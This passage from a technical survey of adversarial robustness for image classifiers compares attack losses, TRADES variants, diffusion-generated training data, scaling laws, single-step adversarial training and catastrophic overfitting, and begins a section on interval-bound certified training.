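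Later work tries to get most of this accuracy from a single attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses during PGD. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) starts with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients early on, then switches to the ratio loss. Its best version also begins the second phase with a few steps that move away from an unlikely class. The table shows accuracy in percent for 28-layer Wide ResNets at 8/255. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

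| Data | Cross-entropy | Ratio loss | Combined | Class by class | Missed by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.44 | 67.29 | 2.99 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.72 | 64.02 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.94 | 38.81 | 5.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.40 | 31.28 | 6.15 |

The cross-entropy attack overstated robustness by 3 to 6 points, and the combined attack removed most of the excess. On CIFAR-10 the combined attack took 275 seconds, about the same as the cross-entropy attack, while the class-by-class attack took 1,938 seconds. Starting with the ratio loss and finishing with cross-entropy was much less effective. The gap was largest on the two datasets with the most classes, as the argument about nearly uniform predictions would suggest, although SVHN, with only ten classes, also showed a gap of more than 4 points.

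A change that causes no error doesn't help an evaluator, but it can still be useful in training. The harmless prediction in the ten-class example has a loss of 2.21, so training on it strongly pushes the model to raise the probability of the correct class. If training brings the highest loss in the allowed set below log 2, the model classifies every input in the set correctly. This may be why better attack objectives make so little difference in training. In the 2020 study by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, TRADES without extra data did best when the training attack used cross-entropy.

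The corrected attack might help training more on data with many classes, where cross-entropy misses more errors, but Robey and colleagues tested BETA training only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it would need 99 attacks per image. At ten steps per attack, that is nearly 1,000 times the compute of ordinary training. Targeting only the most likely wrong classes would take much less compute. In evaluation, Gowal and colleagues found that two target classes were enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

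## Whether the loss still matters with more data and larger models

In the CIFAR-10 comparisons that changed only the loss, robust accuracy rose by one or two points. Those networks trained on 50,000 photographs, plus at most half a million more. The highest-scoring networks now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. Under AutoAttack, the original TRADES network scores 53.1 percent and the current CIFAR-10 leader scores 73.7 percent. Both use the TRADES loss, so the 20-point rise came from other changes. Two later losses, SCORE and the decoupled KL loss, have added less than a point on CIFAR-10 when training includes generated images.

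### The current leaders

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published networks by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any stronger attack has found. Its public leaderboard contains a few more models than its downloadable collection. The best CIFAR-10 network in the collection comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It overtook the networks from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). On ImageNet the top places belong to *MIMIR* (2023), which first trains the network to fill in masked parts of images, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) is close behind. The table gives some of the leading entries, in percent.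 Swin is a type of vision transformer, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and L marks the large version.

| Data and limit | Source | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 82 layers | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 93.25 | 70.69 |
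| ImageNet, 4/255 | *MIMIR* | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *A Comprehensive Study* | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *Revisiting Adversarial Training* | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00 | 57.70 |

All three CIFAR-10 networks use TRADES with β = 5. The effect of the loss is harder to judge on ImageNet, because no two of the leading entries differ only in the loss. *MIMIR* has an information-theoretic justification, but it leads the other Swin-L by 0.12 points, which is six of the 5,000 test images. With the smaller Swin-B, *MIMIR* trails.

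Model size makes a much bigger difference on ImageNet. The four ConvNeXt networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* score 49.5, 52.4, 56.1 and 57.7 percent, from smallest to largest. The training recipes are also elaborate. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes the recipe from *A Comprehensive Study* as 100 epochs with strong random changes to the images, blended pairs of images, softened labels, weight decay and weight averaging. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 300 epochs for the large networks.

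The compute required would be reason enough to prefer a plain loss and a short attack on ImageNet. ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images have. Adversarial training with a three-step attack takes about four times the compute of ordinary training, while ten-step TRADES takes about twelve times. The rankings can't show whether TRADES would be worth the extra compute on ImageNet, and the question remains open.

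### Training on generated images

Wang and colleagues kept the same loss and improved the data. They followed a 2021 recipe by Rebuffi and colleagues almost exactly, but generated the extra images with EDM, a newer diffusion model. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. EDM was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so no outside photographs were used. For runs with a million generated images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the best-scoring fifth in each class.

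Each training batch then mixed 30 percent real images with 70 percent generated ones. An epoch still covered 50,000 images despite the extra data. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent for a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs, at the best and last checkpoints.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
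| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about half a million images, even though the loss and the attack stayed the same. This supports the explanations based on a shortage of data and is evidence against the claim by Robey and colleagues that a mismatched attack objective is the basic cause.

The extra images also make long training worthwhile. Without them, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 slightly lowered the best robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images and large batches, increasing the training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the best robust accuracy from 63.7 to 67.3 percent. The record network of the time had 70 layers and trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million images. It reached 70.69 percent robust accuracy, 4.6 points above the previous best for networks trained without outside photographs,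 and its clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher.

Image quality also matters. Researchers usually measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. When Wang and colleagues stopped the diffusion model after five steps, the FID was 35.5 and robust accuracy was 57.8 percent. With twenty steps and the same number of images, the FID fell to 1.8 and robust accuracy rose to 63.4 percent.

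### Scaling laws and the 90 percent ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this could go. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images from seven generators of different quality. Nearly every image appeared only once. They then fitted several formulas to the results. For perfect images, the main one is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

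where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Worse images raise E, so no amount of poor data can make up for its quality.

According to the fit, network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the 70-layer record network was too large for its data. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same training compute on a narrower 82-layer network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it was 0.9 points more robust. Their best network used a larger compute budget and 500 million training samples.

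The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. The largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by a factor of almost a billion and could easily be far off.

A small human study gives the ceiling some independent support. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed those attacked images to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5 percent. For 727 images, the label no longer seemed valid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of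 something else. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5 percent. Three people from the research team are too few and too close to the work to set a reliable human benchmark, but their accuracy was at least 21 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attacks affect people too.

These scaling laws can't show that the choice of loss no longer matters, because every run used the TRADES loss with β = 5. L in the formula is that loss, and a better objective might lower the curve or the ceiling.

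### SCORE: when the right answer changes

The usual definition of robust error assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the allowed set. The 727 spoiled images suggest that, at 8/255, this fails for about 7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set. Pang and colleagues had already objected to the assumption in 2022, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They proposed a self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Let P(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for an image x, p(x) the network's prediction, and D a distance between two lists of probabilities. The usual error and SCORE are then

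$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(P(x),p(x+\delta)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(P(x+\delta),p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and an attacker can blur it into one that is a cat with probability 0.7. A perfect network answers 0.9 for the original and 0.7 for the blurred image. The usual error compares 0.7 with 0.9 and penalises the network for the difference, while the network's SCORE is zero. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere minimises SCORE and is also as accurate as possible on clean images, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict by this definition.

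The difficulty is that nobody knows P(x + δ). Pang and colleagues got around it with the triangle inequality, which implies that the two errors differ by at most

$$C=\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(P(x),P(x+\delta)\big)$$

C does not depend on the network, so lowering the usual error also lowers an upper bound on SCORE. The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a squared distance between the probabilities replaces it, although squared distances don't obey the inequality either. The bound is weakest where SCORE is most needed, when the true labels change a lot within the allowed set, because C is then large and the two errors can be far apart. In code, SCORE only changes the penalty, and training still uses no information about how the true label changes.

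With a million images from the older diffusion model, a 28-layer SCORE network reached 61.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.1 percent clean accuracy. The TRADES network of Rebuffi and colleagues scored 0.8 points lower on both, despite training for twice as many epochs. At 70 layers, TRADES had 0.5 points higher robust accuracy and the same clean accuracy. The two recipes also differ in batch size and image augmentation, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

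Wang and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES, using the same number of images, batch size and epochs as the SCORE networks, but with images from EDM. Robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher than with SCORE at both network sizes, and clean accuracy was at least 3 points higher. The gain from better images was therefore larger than any gain from SCORE. Pang was an author of both papers, and his return to TRADES suggests that he didn't consider the SCORE loss essential to setting a record.

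### The decoupled KL loss

Cui and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept the divergence in TRADES but looked at what its gradient does. Let a be the list of class scores for the clean image and b the list for the attacked one, and let p and q be the corresponding probabilities. The gradients of KL(p ‖ q) are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial b_i}=q_i-p_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_i}=p_i\sum_j p_j\big[(a_i-a_j)-(b_i-b_j)\big]$$

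The gradient for b is the same as that of a cross-entropy loss with the clean prediction as the label. The gradient for a is the same as that of a weighted squared error, which compares the gaps between class scores on the clean image with the same gaps on the attacked image. The divergence therefore behaves like two separate losses, and the squared error changes only the clean scores.

If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one, its two class scores differ by 0.847 on the clean image and by zero on the attacked one. The gradient for the correct class's score is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.178 on the clean image and 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 on the attacked one. A gradient step therefore lowers the clean score almost as much as it raises the attacked one, which helps explain why TRADES tends to lose clean accuracy.

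Cui and colleagues let the squared error act on the attacked scores as well. In this example, that would strengthen their gradient from −0.2 to about −0.38 if both parts have equal weight. They also replaced the weights pᵢpⱼ, which come from a single image, with averages over all images of the class. On a confidently classified image, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the original weight is only 0.01, so the squared error has almost no effect.

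According to figures from Croce and colleagues, a 28-layer network trained with this loss and generated images reaches 67.73 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.31 percent for the TRADES network of the same size by Wang and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.3 points higher.

Without generated images, a 34-layer network trained with the loss reaches 57.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is 0.9 points higher than a 2020 network whose training also perturbs the weights, and 0.7 points lower than a 2022 network that relies on a better augmentation strategy and has 3.4 points more clean accuracy. Because these training recipes were developed separately, gaps of this size are weak evidence about the loss alone.

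### What the loss contributes next to data and size

The table compares the loss with other choices. The first seven rows come from ablations by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, all with TRADES. The row on cross-entropy comes from Gowal and colleagues, who used half a million extra photographs and a similar combination of attacks. The last row compares the decoupled KL network with its closest TRADES counterpart. All figures are percentages of test images.

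| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 million generated images | 54.37 | 63.35 | +9.0 |
| Improve image quality, FID 35.5 to 1.8 | 57.78 | 63.35 | +5.6 |
| Train for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | 63.69 | 67.31 | +3.6 |
| Use 70 wider layers instead of 28 | 63.35 | 65.54 | +2.2 |
| Raise the batch size from 128 to 2,048 | 63.90 | 65.50 | +1.6 |
| Generate 50 million images instead of 1 million | 63.35 | 64.53 | +1.2 |
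| Raise β in TRADES from 2 to 5 | 62.32 | 63.35 | +1.0 |
| Replace cross-entropy with TRADES | 58.41 | 59.45 | +1.0 |
| Replace TRADES with decoupled KL | 67.31 | 67.73 | +0.4 |

The gains from a better loss, more data and a larger model can't simply be added together, because each depends on the other settings. Fifty million images are of little use to a small network that trains briefly. A better loss still helps about as much as a larger batch, which matters because gaining a point at this level could otherwise take a great deal of compute. Gowal and colleagues measured nearly the same gain from the loss with and without extra photographs, so there is no sign yet that more data makes the loss irrelevant. The missing experiment would compare cross-entropy with TRADES on tens of millions of generated images, with weight decay and all other settings equal.

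*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also looks for gains outside the comparison of predictions that defines TRADES. It uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images, adding a learning signal during adversarial training that pulls the classifier's representations towards those of the diffusion model. This improved the results consistently across datasets and settings.

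In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) bends. Under TRADES, decoupled KL and a third training method, robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU, the activation in the record CIFAR-10 networks, has a largest second derivative of only 0.5. Those networks may therefore become more robust with a sharper activation and the same loss, but each of Yu and colleagues' results comes from a single run on a much smaller network.

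### Recovering clean accuracy

Generated data has recovered much of the clean accuracy that models used to lose through adversarial training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with 28-layer networks, a million generated images raised clean accuracy from 84.6 to 91.1 percent. Several recent methods try to recover more by changing what the network learns from each image.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, but reduced the attack on only the training images closest to the decision boundary. The network classifies these images correctly, but an attack one tenth the usual size can change its prediction. Reducing the attack on them hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small attack improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness.

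Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed attack size near the boundary. It also adds a consistency term, for which the trainer makes two augmented versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The term encourages the network's prediction on this blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two versions before the attack. They report better trade-offs than four standard baselines and 14 later methods, but attacking two versions of every image takes more computation than a plain PGD update.

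*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary cross-entropy and separates training for clean accuracy from training for robust accuracy. One copy of the network trains on clean images and another on attacked ones. A third set of weights follows a running average of both, and from a certain point in training the two copies periodically restart from it. The clean copy adds only one ordinary update, so the method needs about as much computation as TRADES. The paper reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods.

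It is unconfirmed whether the baselines in either paper were tuned as carefully as the proposed methods. The motivating experiment for RAAT is well controlled because it changes only the attack size on selected images, but this does not show that the comparison with 18 other methods is also well controlled. The main concern with *Generalist++* is weight averaging, which is built into the method and also improves plain adversarial training. A fair baseline would also need weight averaging, along with the same weight decay and augmentation.

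MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, avoids the tuning problem by combining the outputs of an accurate ordinary classifier with those of an existing robust one, without any training. In the RobustBench figures, the combination reaches 83.1 percent clean and 41.8 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.2 and 42.7 percent for the best single network. On ImageNet, it gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy over the Swin-L of *A Comprehensive Study* and loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy. However, it has to run two large networks on every input.

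## Single-step training and the cost of robustness

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, so limiting the attack to a single gradient step makes training require much less computation. But single-step training can fail abruptly and leave a network with almost no robustness. On standard datasets, extra noise prevents this failure about as well as a penalty derived from an analysis of its cause, and takes roughly a third of the time. With further refinements, single-step methods come within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10.

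### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss at the clean image and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For a deep network, this assumes that the loss rises linearly over the whole step.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) removes the extra forward and backward pass that even a one-step attack needs. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the method uses it to update both. It repeats this m times on the same batch of images, then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. It also divides the number of epochs by m, so the total compute is about the same as for ordinary training.

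A CIFAR-10 network trained with eight repeats had 86.0 percent clean accuracy and 46.3 percent robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts. With two repeats, clean accuracy rose to 91.5 percent and robust accuracy fell to 33.4 percent. Both networks took about 13 hours to train.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works because each attack starts from a non-zero perturbation. They tested this with ordinary FGSM training, changing only the attack's starting point and step size. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All the networks were trained with a learning rate that rises and then falls, and with half-precision arithmetic, which is faster.

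| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.38 | 46.18 | 21 |
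| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

A random start therefore turned a useless defence into a reasonable one without extra computation. Wong and colleagues concluded that it makes FGSM training as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8 percent that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but PGD training was 4.6 points more robust when both used the same recipe.

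Most of the reduction in training time also came from the recipe. On the hardware used by Wong and colleagues, the original PGD code took 83 hours. With a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and 10 epochs instead of 205, PGD training reached 45 percent robust accuracy in 17 minutes. FGSM training reached it in 6 minutes. The total speed-up was nearly 800-fold, of which the single-step attack contributed a factor of less than three.

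On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4 percent robust accuracy in 12 hours on four GPUs. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3 percent, though its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. At 4/255, free training had 0.9 points higher robust accuracy and 5 points higher clean accuracy.

A one-step attack is so weak that the robustness from training on it could be an illusion caused by gradient masking. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for two small MNIST networks with an exact verifier, which proved 96.8 percent of test digits safe at ε = 0.1 for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7 percent for the PGD-trained one.

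### How robustness collapses

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually.

To see how this can happen, suppose, as a made-up example, that the margin at a distance of t/255 along the FGSM direction is 1 − t + t²/8. The collapse then develops as follows.

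1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear around each image. One full step lands near the worst case, so training on the attacked image improves robustness.
2. Training only ever corrects the network at the end of the step. The network can therefore reduce its loss by bending the margin back up at that point, without raising it in between.
3. The FGSM attack now steps over the errors. In the example, the margin falls at first, so FGSM moves the full distance to t = 8, where the margin is 1 again. At t = 4 the margin is −1 and the network is wrong.
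4. The attacked images are now no harder than the clean ones, so training on them no longer removes the errors. PGD takes smaller steps and finds them.

Measurements on real networks fit this account. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network had been trained at 8/255, and its accuracy was high against steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

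Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 percent in one epoch. This collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, and the table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one. The cosine in the last row measures how closely the FGSM and PGD attack directions agree, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

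| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The agreement between the two attacks starts to decline 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy falls, so logging once per epoch gives no reliable warning. A weak test can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 percent while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

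Pan argues that training doesn't recover because the collapse barely changes the training loss. Along a straight line from a still-robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Gradient descent on this loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

Other papers describe the collapse by what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger pattern in the input. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, since a network could learn such a shortcut with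 little change in its training loss.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy on that batch dropped suddenly. With this check, FGSM training from the clean image reached 38.9 percent robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1 percent because training ended so early.

### A gradient penalty against plain noise

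Apart from losses that contain a certified bound, most remedies add randomness to the attack or a penalty to the loss. The choice between them depends partly on why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought the attacked images need to cover the whole allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that this diversity is not crucial and that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

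After a random start and a step of ε, about half the pixels end at the limit and the rest are spread evenly between zero and the limit. This makes the perturbation about 18 percent shorter than the one from plain FGSM. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches the limit again, and the random start failed with this step size in the table above.

A random start is also not enough at larger ε. At 16/255, it gave 22.2 percent robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7 percent for ten-step PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which penalises local curvature directly. It adds a multiple of this term to the training loss:

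$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

Here η is random noise of size up to ε. The term is zero if the gradient points the same way with and without the noise, as it does when the loss is linear. Reducing the term requires differentiating these pixel gradients with respect to the weights, and computing these second derivatives makes GradAlign slow.

N-FGSM adds no new term to the loss. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) treats the method's random noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack, so the noise may exceed the attacker's limit, ε. In the usual setting, N-FGSM draws noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes an FGSM step of ε from the noisy image and does not clip the total change to ε, so a pixel can change by up to 3ε.

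In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared both methods with PGD training at 8/255. All three methods used the same network on each dataset, the same 100-epoch schedule and weight averaging. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent and training time in minutes, averaged over three runs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD | GradAlign, minutes | N-FGSM, minutes | PGD, minutes |
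|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.99 | 47.77 | 50.49 | 94 | 32 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.37 | 24.86 | 26.90 | 94 | 34 | 117 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.87 | 18.79 | 19.77 | 599 | 136 | 476 |

GradAlign is slightly ahead on the two CIFAR datasets, by margins no larger than the variation between runs, and N-FGSM is clearly ahead on Tiny ImageNet. GradAlign takes about three to four times as long as N-FGSM. On Tiny ImageNet, it takes longer than PGD training, which it is meant to replace, and produces a less robust model. These results cover only one attack size, and GradAlign's penalty was designed for larger attacks.

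In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the network's class scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment too and keep only the noise.

The success of N-FGSM is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on shorter perturbations, because its perturbations are typically about one and a half times as long as those of plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues raise this objection and attribute the benefit of noise to variation in the size of the perturbation. When the size keeps changing, correcting the loss at one fixed distance does not protect the network.

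### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates how far the attack should go. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic along the step and bends downwards, it is highest at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

In the made-up example, if the loss is the negative of the margin, its slope is 1 at the start and −1 after the full step. Then r = −1 and the formula gives 8/2 = 4, exactly where the error is worst. If the loss is linear, r is 1 and the method uses the largest step it allows.

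SORA needs hardly any more computation than FGSM. Training already computes g for the attack, and it can obtain g′ by extending the backward pass of the weight update to the pixels. But g′ is only available after the attack, so SORA applies the estimate to the next batch and smooths it over time. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, limits the step to 2ε and, for each pixel value, draws a random step between zero and the estimated best. With these changes, the theorem guides the choice of step size but doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the worst case.

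The next table gives percentages of test images at 8/255 for PathMNIST (a set of biomedical images) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER penalises examples on which the attack lowers the loss.

| Method | Clean, PathMNIST | AutoAttack, PathMNIST | Clean, ImageNet-100 | AutoAttack, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
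| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

The difference on PathMNIST is large, but every method ran with fixed settings, and those for the competing methods came mostly from earlier work on CIFAR. Teymourian and colleagues consider this a fair test because searching for new settings on every dataset defeats the purpose of fast training. They also tried other settings for the competing methods and report that none worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

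On PathMNIST, removing the estimated step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 percent. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered it by only 0.2 points, which is weak support for the claim that variety is very important. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so the curvature estimate had little effect there. The paper treats multi-step PGD training as an upper bound and claims the highest robustness only among single-step methods.

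Pan makes a stronger claim for a method that resets the weights. The method trains on clean cross-entropy plus two penalties on the difference between the model's scores on clean and attacked images. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it.

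This method reached 50.45 percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.49 percent for PGD training with weight averaging. It led by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny ImageNet. A CIFAR run took about an hour, half as long as PGD training. The reset never took effect on the two harder datasets, so the gains there come from the penalties, whose weights Pan tuned for each dataset. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53 percent. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

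### Costs and accuracies in one setup

The last table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using figures from Pan and Yao, who trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 for 100 epochs. One pass means a forward and a backward pass, and the pass counts come from the algorithms themselves. LIET, a 2025 method that Pan and Yao helped invent, is the most robust of the two-pass methods shown. It removes label information from the attack's starting point.

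| Method | Passes per update | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 69.17 | 37.28 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 77.66 | 43.09 | 32 |
| Free | 1, with repeated batches | 75.20 | 44.34 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 78.59 | 47.77 | 32 |
| GradAlign | More than 2, with second derivatives | 79.39 | 47.99 | 94 |
| LIET | 2 | 80.68 | 49.99 | 43 |
| PGD | 1 per attack step, plus 1 | 85.35 | 44.33 | 116 |
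| PGD, weight averaging | 1 per attack step, plus 1 | 82.36 | 50.49 | 117 |

Plain FGSM keeps 37 percent robust accuracy here only because Pan and Yao selected the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Random-start training was still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM. Wong and colleagues trained for at most 30 epochs, which left less time for a collapse.

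PGD training appears twice because weight averaging changes its result by 6 points. Pan and Yao apply averaging to the single-step methods, so the fair comparison is with PGD training in the last row. N-FGSM has 2.7 points lower robust accuracy and 3.8 points lower clean accuracy, but trains in just over a quarter of the time. LIET reduces the gap in robust accuracy to 0.5 points with 11 more minutes of training.

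## Interval bounds against tighter bounds in certified training

Unlike PGD and single-step training, certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Of the several ways to compute this bound, interval bound propagation (IBP) is the loosest, yet it usually trains the best networks at large attack sizes because its loss is easier to optimise with gradient descent. Tighter bounds can do better at small attack sizes, but they take far more computation.

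### From a bound to a training loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. If $z_j$ is the score of class j and y is the correct class, then

$$-\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(z_j-z_y)\Big)$$

The loss rises whenever any of the differences rises, so upper bounds on the differences give an upper bound on the loss. One training update on one image works as follows.

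1. Replace each pixel value by the interval of values the attacker can give it.
2. Pass these intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on every class score.
3. For each wrong class, take its upper bound and subtract the lower bound of the correct class. The result is the worst score difference.
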